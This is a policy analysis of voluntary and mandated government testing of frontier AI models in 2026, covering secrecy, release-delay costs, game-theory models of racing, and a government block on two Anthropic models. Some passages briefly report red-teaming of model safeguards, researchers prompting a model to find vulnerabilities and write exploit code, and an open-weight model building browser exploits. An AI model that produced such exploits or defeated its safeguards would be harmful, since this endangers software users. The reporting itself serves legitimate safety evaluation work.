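The dataset trial was a joint project of OpenMined and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI hosted a language model's non-public training data, and the partners used PySyft to investigate it without revealing proprietary or sensitive information. With PySyft, a researcher can write code using a mock version of the data, and the owner approves the code before it runs on the real data. This works better for precise questions, such as how many documents describe a certain pathogen, than for open-ended browsing.

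A developer can sometimes substitute one kind of access for another. According to Charnock and colleagues, a company unwilling to share documents can offer deeper access to the model instead, and one that can spare little time can provide richer information so that evaluators work faster.

### What stays exposed

Whatever protections are used, someone must receive the test results, and whoever does learns what the model can do. The parties can decide who that is, and an enclave can enforce their decision. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI received the model's full answers. An enclave could instead release only a total score, but that would make it harder for the evaluator to notice faulty questions or tasks the model refused but could have done.

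The model's existence is also hard to conceal from the evaluator, who has to sign an agreement and reserve time for the work. A rival could also estimate an upper limit on the model's size from the hardware used to run it. The pilot's account, for example, states that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Encryption cannot stop evaluators from later using or disclosing what they learned during a test. To limit that risk, developers still depend on their choice of evaluator, nondisclosure agreements and cooling-off periods.

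Ordinary black-box tests never required the weights to leave the company, so the developer's side of the problem was largely solved before anyone used an enclave. Enclaves mainly help the evaluator, by hiding its questions. They could also help developers, because governments with classified questions would have less reason to ask for the weights, but so far the evidence comes from one small model that was already on sale. White-box tests of closed models look technically possible, though nobody had published a trial by early 2026. Technology helps least with studies like METR's at Anthropic, where the evaluators have to read and understand the secrets to do their job.

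## How far does testing set a developer back against its rivals?

Testing can delay a release even when it reveals no secrets, and this delay is the main part of the competition objection. Staff also have to support the evaluators, the company may lose the use of its own model during the review, and rivals may learn that a launch is coming. These drawbacks matter more when rivals release their models without submitting them for testing.

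After CAISI announced its May 2026 agreements, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, argued that required tests would slow American developers and put them at a disadvantage against foreign peers. It did not estimate the size of the disadvantage, which depends on how many days a test adds to the schedule and how far a developer falls behind in that time.

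### How many days does a test add?

Developers and evaluators rarely publish a test's start and end dates. The known testing periods range from about a week, for two Claude models, to the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows.

Outside testing can run while a developer finishes its own pre-release work, which normally includes running safety tests, adjusting the safeguards and writing the system card. If both start at the same time, outside testing delays the release only by the number of days it continues after that work is done. For a developer whose own work takes 20 days, a 14-day testing window adds no delay, a 30-day window adds 10 days, and a 90-day window adds 70.

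UK AISI probably tested GPT-5.5 in this parallel way, since OpenAI was still changing the safeguards when UK AISI attacked them. UK AISI did not finish part of its work on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and there is no sign that either release waited for it. A developer that chooses its own release date can keep the added delay close to zero, although the test may then be incomplete.

The August framework may change this, because officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready for launch. By that stage most of the developer's own checks are over, so a 30-day review could delay the launch by close to 30 days. Fixing any serious flaw the review found would delay it further, though the developer would have had to fix the flaw at some point.

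The longest documented waits came from government intervention, not from testing agreements. The government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). OpenAI's wait was shorter. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported the request to stagger GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and general release followed thirteen days later, on 9 July. It is unclear how soon OpenAI would have released the model to everyone without the request.

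### Staff time, expense and surprise

The law firm Pillsbury advises companies that may take part in the American framework to keep records of their evaluations and release approvals, control who can use unreleased models, and bring their engineering, security, privacy and legal teams together before a launch. A careful developer would do much of this anyway. It is harder to spare the few specialists who can answer an evaluator's questions.

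The computing costs are modest for a large company. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used UK AISI's full allowance of 100 million tokens would cost $1,000, and several hundred attempts would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Large developers can also spare staff when they choose to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and safeguards work, after moving dozens of technical staff earlier. Supporting a test should take far fewer people.

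Losing the element of surprise probably does a developer little harm too. Rivals knew about GPT-5.6 two weeks before its general release, but two weeks is too short to train a frontier model, so a competitor could only bring forward the release of one that was almost finished. The news may not have come from an evaluator either. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relayed a report of what Sam Altman had told OpenAI's own staff, including that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

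### How much ground does a delay lose?

One way to measure a delay is by how far the best models would advance while one developer waits. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(d/110) over a delay of d days.

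A second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The last column of the table compares each window with a lead of 6 to 12 months, roughly the most that American developers usually have over Chinese ones, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

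| Length of delay | Growth in time horizon | Rise in Epoch's index | Share of a 6- to 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | 0.5 points | 4–8% |
| 30 days | 1.21 times | 1.2 points | 8–16% |
| 90 days | 1.77 times | 3.5 points | 25–49% |

METR put the longest time horizon among public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. If a developer held back a 27-hour model for 30 days and the trend continued, the best rival model would reach about 33 hours by release. After a 90-day delay, the rival would reach about 48 hours.

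The gaps between leading models help show which delays matter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it was released on 9 November, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the October issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1.

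A 14-day delay is much smaller in effect than any of those gaps. A 90-day delay amounts to 3.5 points, slightly more than the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, so it could change a developer's rank. The effect of the 30-day window is hard to distinguish from noise, because Epoch's published scores for GPT-6 Astra differ by three points, with 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 in November.

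#### Leads come in jumps

The table assumes steady progress, but models improve in jumps. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic held the record alone for at most eight days. On Epoch's trend, a five-point gain should take more than four months, but OpenAI closed a gap that size in about a week because its next model was already on the way. If Anthropic alone had waited another 14 days, OpenAI would have reached the new level first. A delay worth half a point on the trend could therefore have erased Anthropic's entire lead, though that lead was going to be very short anyway.

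If progress is speeding up, the table also understates the loss. Fable 5.2 scored above Epoch's earlier trend, though Bogaart and colleagues warned that this was only one data point.

#### Benchmarks and real work

The table may also overstate the loss. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from index scores with the length of tasks that models manage inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. On those figures, a customer who waits a month for a model misses less improvement in practice than the benchmarks suggest.

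Equal growth in time horizon does not always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If that also holds for the 3.6-month figure, the factor for a 30-day delay is between about 1.19 and 1.23. The horizons of individual models are less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than the effect of a 90-day delay.

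Customers may not care much about small differences on a combined index. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167, so a company buying a coding assistant might have preferred Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall rank. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

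### Does being first pay?

Falling behind rivals hurts a developer commercially only if it loses customers or fails to attract new ones. The available evidence, from 2025, is mixed. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build products on language models and published the results in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 11% had switched suppliers, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Most of these customers would presumably wait a few weeks for their supplier's next model.

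Early leads did not last, however. According to the same report, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32%. Customers were not locked in, and a developer that fell behind could win them later with a better model.

Some evidence, however, suggests that being first with a new ability helps a developer keep users. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. Users can easily switch models there, and many soon do. But some of a model's earliest users stayed far longer than later ones, apparently because it was the first to do a job they needed done. A two-week delay could lose those users if a rival introduced the same ability in the meantime, but would matter less for a routine upgrade.

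None of this measures the effect of releasing a few weeks late. The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June is the closest thing to an experiment. Five months later the company had what Nolan called a "blockbuster" stock market listing. The interruption did not ruin Anthropic, but without figures on how many customers left and how many returned, it is impossible to say how much the twenty days hurt its business.

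### Anthropic's six-week training delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

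The share price is weak evidence that delay does a developer little harm, because Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks and the same post contained other proposals that could have moved the price. At most, it suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do lasting damage.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, tried to model how long Anthropic's pause would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a median delay of only two to three days, which the group thought was a slight underestimate. The delay is small because the company's other research continues. The pause may also have fitted Anthropic's plans. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and would use its computing power for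 later stages during the pause.

Amodei compared the delay with the gaps between competing developers, while Lifland estimated when dangerous abilities would arrive. Neither figure measures the sales a developer would lose by releasing a finished model later.

A training delay makes even the developer's own researchers wait for the new model, but when a test delays only the release, they can usually go on using the model to build the next one. A 30-day release delay could therefore cost the company up to 30 days of sales while barely slowing its research. It also postpones when rivals can collect the model's answers for distillation.

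### Limits on a company's own staff

A release delay sets a developer back much more if it can't use the model in the meantime. Axios reported that under the August framework "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might be unable to use their model freely while the government evaluated it. But "employees" could mean government employees, or the limit could apply only to the copy held for testing, and outsiders can't check which reading is right.

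If Nolan's interpretation is right, estimates for a related proposal suggest how far testing would set a developer back. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a much more capable new model to improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such a wait using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than the wait because each model helps build the next, so lost time accumulates. Researchers can limit the delay by continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

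Lifland's estimates of the delay from a 14-day wait were lower, at about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Both sets of estimates are for a rule that applies repeatedly as AI improves. A single 30-day review would set a developer back far less, especially if staff could keep using an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

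If only companies that volunteered for testing had to observe the limits, their research would slow while their rivals' did not, and they would lose more ground with each model they submitted. This may be the largest competitive disadvantage that voluntary testing could create, but the concern rests on an ambiguous sentence about a secret document. Anthropic evidently considers a short restriction tolerable, since it is trying the 14-day version on its own.

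### Who bears the larger share?

A test requires much the same paperwork from a company with 50 employees as from one with 5,000, and the smaller company may have no security or legal team to spare. A month's delay also hurts a company more when it depends on one product and has little cash. But few small developers have a model strong enough for the framework to cover.

Uncertainty may be a bigger problem for developers that officials haven't briefed on the framework. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained it. Those companies can plan a 30-day review into their schedules from the start. Others may not discover that they want or need one until they have finished all the work they could have done during it.

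Open-weight models are reportedly excluded from testing, so their makers get a head start of up to 30 days over a closed competitor that submits. On Epoch's trend, 30 days is worth 1.2 points, which would not close the current gap between open and closed models. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier.

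Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend on grounds of risk. Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. A closed model with the same abilities might face a month of review, even though its developer could withdraw it later, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model's weights.

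American testing agreements don't delay Chinese releases. A 30-day wait for each new American model would use up 8–16% of a 6- to 12-month lead, and a 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half. The objection is therefore fairly strong against the original draft of the executive order and much weaker against the signed version. In both cases, the wait would shorten the lead only in the models customers can buy. American researchers would still have the newer model, unless the rules limited its use inside the company.

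### Can a passed test win customers?

Testing could also help a developer compete. A bank or hospital choosing between two similar models might prefer the one that government experts had examined. Pillsbury mentions that records of evaluations and release decisions may help companies explain their practices to customers and business partners. Open-weight developers worry about "government-approved" rivals, which implies that they expect testing to give those rivals some advantage.

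The executive order offers developers a more direct benefit, because the trusted partners that get a covered model early may become paying customers. Some probably already are, since the government said the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

However, there are no public sales figures to show that a government test attracts buyers. CAISI does not certify models, and it has published little about the closed models it tests, so a customer usually can't tell whether a model did well. A developer can say that CAISI tested its model, but most of its main American rivals can say the same.

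Agreeing to testing does not guarantee government contracts either. Anthropic, an early signer of a testing agreement, tried in March 2026 to limit military use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House then banned all military use of the model.

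## Will developers submit to testing if rivals may not?

How much a developer loses by testing depends partly on what its rivals do. If every company delays release by 30 days for testing, none falls behind the others, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to those that don't. Each company may therefore refuse to test even if universal testing would leave them all better off, which economists call a collective action problem.

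### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to submit a new model for testing. Each test makes the public trust AI a little more, which is worth 1 to each company. A company that submits its model loses 1 in staff time and delay. If only one company submits, business worth 1 also moves from it to its rival. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

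| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A does not test | A gets 2, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

If developers A and B both test, each gains 2 in trust and spends 1 on testing, for a net gain of 1. If only A tests, it gains 1 in trust, spends 1 on testing and loses 1 in business to B, for a net loss of 1. B gains the trust and the extra business without spending anything on testing.

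In this prisoner's dilemma, neither company tests. A does better by skipping the test whatever B does, getting 2 rather than 1 if B tests and 0 rather than −1 if B skips. The same is true for B, so both end with 0, though both would have had 1 if they had tested.

A company breaks even on its own test here, because the trust it gains is worth as much as the test costs. The only reason to skip testing is that business moves from one rival to the other when only one of them tests. If a company that tested alone lost L to its rival instead of 1, skipping would be better by exactly L.

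Now suppose each company gains another 2 when both test, for a total of 3, perhaps because customers who distrusted the whole industry start buying. Each company then does better to test if the other tests (3 rather than 2) and to skip if the other skips (0 rather than −1), so mutual testing and mutual skipping are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

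The outcome now depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A thinks B will test with probability p, testing gives A an average of 4p − 1 and skipping gives it 2p, so A tests if p is above one half. More generally, if a lone tester would lose L, the threshold is L/2. With a loss of only 0.2, A tests if it thinks the chance that B will test is above 10%.

### What a mandate changes

A mandate adds a penalty for skipping testing. In the first game, a penalty above 1 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does, and each company ends with 1 instead of 0. So a company doesn't contradict itself if it refuses to test alone but asks for a law that makes everyone test. If the government catches only half of the companies that skip, the fine must exceed 2 to have the same effect.

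Foreign competition makes this harder. Suppose a foreign rival outside the law takes business worth e from each domestic company that tests. When both domestic companies test, each gets 1 − e, so they gain from the mandate only if e is below 1. The penalty must also exceed 1 + e, because a company that skips testing avoids losing business to the foreign rival as well as to the domestic one.

| Version of the game | Each company's payoff if both test | Will they test without a law? | Penalty that makes testing better whatever the other does |
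|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | No | Above 1 |
| Bonus of 2 when both test | 3 | Yes, if each puts the chance that the other will test above 1/2 | Above 1 |
| Foreign rival | 1 − e | No | Above 1 + e |
| Bonus and foreign rival | 3 − e | Yes, if each puts that chance above (1 + e)/2, which is impossible once e reaches 1 | Above 1 + e |

With both the bonus and the foreign rival, a mandate helps the companies most when e is between 1 and 3. Voluntary testing breaks down in that range, but both companies would still be better off under a mandate than with no testing. If e is above 3, a mandate would leave them worse off than no testing.

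A law that also covered foreign companies selling in the country would lower e, though those companies could still win customers elsewhere. Domestic developers might also move abroad. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national rules could lead countries to compete over regulation without making development more responsible.

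The payoffs also leave out any harm a dangerous model might do to other people. A government could reasonably require tests even when e is above 1, but it should then expect the companies to oppose the law.

### What race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a bleaker model, in which n teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes the teams' hostility to one another, h. When h is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when h is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

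If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(hn), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With µ at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two fully hostile teams, 80% for five such teams, and zero for two teams half as hostile.

More information can make the race more dangerous. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Rivals can learn how strong a model is from a published test score, but not from a result that only the evaluator and the developer see.

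But the model describes a single race with one winner, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and repeatedly overtake one another. It also assumes that cutting safety gives a real advantage. When that advantage is small compared with the differences in ability (a high µ), teams in the model take every precaution. A short test of a finished system is probably closer to that case than to a race in which safety research slows the whole project.

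Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expected repeated dealings to help. Companies that meet again can build trust and retaliate against a rival that cheats, so their situation may look more like a stag hunt than a single prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation:

- companies trust one another to cooperate;
- they gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
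- they lose little by cooperating alone;
- they gain little by exploiting a rival that cooperates;
- they all do badly if nobody cooperates.

In the two-company game, the bonus raises the gains from cooperation, while a penalty reduces what a company gains by exploiting its rival. Drug makers also profit from speed, but Askell and colleagues think these companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of failures.

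Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they acknowledge that this may not be true in AI. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first is worth little, both L and the problem are small.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, worry that companies will be punished for taking worthwhile risks. They simulated a population of companies that race in pairs and copy strategies that do well. A careful company pays for precautions, while a careless one moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in their main example, but may lose all its winnings in a disaster.

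At that speed, companies take precautions even without rules if the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, companies do better overall by skipping precautions. In between, each company skips them, although all would do better if they all took them. Punishing every company that skips precautions can help in this middle range, but it also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk range. Regulators often can't tell in advance which range applies.

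Han and colleagues therefore propose voluntary pledges. Companies that pledge to be careful are punished if they break the pledge, while those that never pledge remain free to take risks. In the simulations, this produced more safety in the middle range of risk than punishment alone, without over-regulating the low-risk range. But when punishing a company slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some companies made pledges and broke them.

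Two assumptions limit what this result can show about testing. The simulation counts only the companies' own winnings, so it can treat a 30% chance of disaster as low risk. Including harm to the public would shrink the range in which carelessness is best. The simulation also assumes that someone punishes companies that break their pledges, which is why the pledges work. No publicly known penalty applies to an American developer that signs a testing agreement and then withholds a model.

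The 2026 estimates by Gould and Bostock and by Lifland assume a waiting period, so they don't show whether a company would wait if its rivals did not.

### Would good developers reveal themselves?

There is also an economic argument that companies will want tests even without a law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed it in 1981. Suppose four developers have models that fully informed customers would value at 90, 70, 50 and 30, depending on how safe they are. If no developer reveals its test results, customers pay the average, 60. The two best developers can charge more by revealing their results, so they do. Customers then value the two remaining models at 40 on average, so the developer whose model is worth 50 reveals its result as well. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can infer that its model is worth 30.

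Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, developers with safe models would seek out tests, and a rival's refusal would help them. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed evidence, particularly from healthcare, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often does not happen.

One reason it might fail for AI is the cost of the test. If revealing a result costs 15 in the example, the developer worth 50 gets 35 by revealing it and 40 by staying silent. The two weaker developers then both stay silent, and customers cannot tell them apart.

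Customers also rarely see what a government test found, so a developer that did well may look the same to them as one that was never tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry and listed pre-deployment testing among the subjects the public lacks information about.

Even clear test results might not change what customers buy. Customers have reason to pay for protection from harm, but much of the harm that government evaluators look for would fall on other people. A company that wants a coding assistant, for example, loses little if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack.

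Unravelling also requires developers to know how safe their models are. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) points out that Grossman and Milgrom assumed companies already had this information. If companies must pay to get it, silence may mean only that they did not test, so customers penalise silence less. AI developers do test their own models, but an outside evaluator may find something they missed, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5's safeguards.

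Polinsky and Shavell also found that a duty to disclose may lead companies to test less, because companies that cannot keep bad news quiet have less reason to look for it. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the circumstances. In the model in Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. A law that made AI developers publish their findings without requiring them to test could therefore discourage them from looking for dangerous abilities. Requiring the tests would reduce this problem.

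Developers can also influence which test they take, because they negotiate their agreements with evaluators. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could get more information to buyers by raising the standard for a pass.

Voluntary testing has worked better where buyers could use the results. In 1894 American fire insurers founded the predecessor of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety. According to Dranove and Jin, this let makers of good products distinguish themselves from inferior competitors.

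### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful test of what happens when nobody enforces companies' promises. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to join. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how far a company had to cut its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

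In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

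Companies in the programme started out dirtier than their peers and improved more slowly. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to companies that had not joined.

The evidence that members improved more slowly is inconclusive. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership on emissions relative to the rest of the industry was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. But none of the analyses showed that the programme made members improve faster.

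*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, dealt more directly with the possibility that dirtier companies had chosen to join. It covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used information about each company's other plants to help separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. It again found no reduction in pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity and measured relative to plant size, was 7–9% higher.

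Outside checks alone did not solve the problem either. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents.

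King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's programme, run by the institute whose confidential reports led to the *Critical Mass* case. That institute could turn to a government regulator, and it twice revealed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one instance. The nuclear programme also covered fewer companies, which competed less with one another. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation.

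AI testing has some of the nuclear programme's advantages. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and government evaluators examine the models instead of relying on the companies' reports. But frontier developers compete fiercely, and CAISI has no power to block a release. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the number of developers that have signed agreements is a poor measure of how much safer their models are.

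### Which game were developers playing in 2026?

Five American developers signed testing agreements, which none of them would have done in the basic game. OpenAI and Anthropic had American agreements for about 21 months before the other three joined, while their main rivals had none. This suggests that they expected to lose little by signing or to gain something for themselves.

The later signatures could fit a stag hunt, since each company that signs makes signing safer for the next. Companies may also take part because they fear the government. The government's export-control action against Anthropic came after all five companies had signed, so it can't be why they joined, but it may be part of why they stay.

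These explanations lead to different predictions. If testing is only a small burden, the other developers should continue even if one leaves. If the situation is a stag hunt, one departure could lead to more. If developers take part mainly because they fear the government, participation should fall when officials lose interest.

Even if all developers agree to testing, they can still compete over how much of it to accept. The basic game fits this choice better than it fits the decision to sign. Some companies reportedly pushed for a much shorter testing window, and developers have mostly granted only the shallower kinds of access. These limits don't prove that developers fear falling behind, because confidentiality and staff time could also explain them.

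Chinese developers, which are outside the American agreements, are the obvious foreign rivals. The value of e should be much lower for the 30-day window than for the original 90 days. But nobody has measured how much trust the tests create, so nobody can say whether e is below 1. If the government keeps the results secret, the gain in trust is probably smaller, and a mandate is more likely to leave domestic companies worse off. Publishing the results after a model's release could increase trust without revealing the model's abilities early enough for rivals to rush out a response.

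A penalty for refusing all testing would change little for companies that have already signed. A mandate would also have to set a minimum length and depth of testing to stop them from competing over how little to accept.

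## What else do developers fear from government testing?

Some worries about government testing would remain even if no secrets leaked and every rival took part. Companies and their sympathisers fear that voluntary testing will become a licensing requirement, that early access gives officials power over a developer, and that politicians will control the evaluator. Two governments may make conflicting demands, and an evaluator's written warning may be used in a lawsuit. Much of the evidence comes from June 2026, when the American government blocked access to two Anthropic models.

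### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

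In a letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

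The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised its concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the government had turned to export controls only after spending hours begging Anthropic to cooperate.

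The block ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

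Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the block was imposed, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. CAISI mattered more at the end, when it tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Readers have only the company's word for this because, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June.

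Refusing government tests would not have protected Anthropic, since the complaint came from another company. But the episode shows how officials can use their power over a release to get more access. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic had long supported testing, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded under pressure.

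The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that this kind of leverage is inherent in vetting before release. If a developer needs the government's approval before it can earn revenue from a model, officials can start with reasonable safety demands and later ask for control over what the model may say. This risk exists in any system where officials can hold up a release, but testing alone does not give them that power. CAISI cannot block a model, and the Commerce Department blocked these two under export-control law.

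The Atlantic Council article proposes limits on emergency blocks. The government would have to publish its criteria and make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. It would send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the block would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

The same article suggests that the export-control bureau should act only on a written finding by CAISI. This would give technical experts more influence, but it would also make a CAISI test riskier for the company that submits to it. The article says that companies may stop sharing information if it can trigger enforcement, and that the thresholds for review should not depend on what they volunteer. That is difficult while testing is voluntary, because CAISI would know most about the developers that cooperate. Testing the released models of companies that do not take part, using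 the same criteria, could partly address this.

### Does a voluntary test become a licence?

Executive Order 14409's clause against mandatory licensing only limits what officials can claim the order itself authorises. It does not stop them from using other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days after Trump signed the order.

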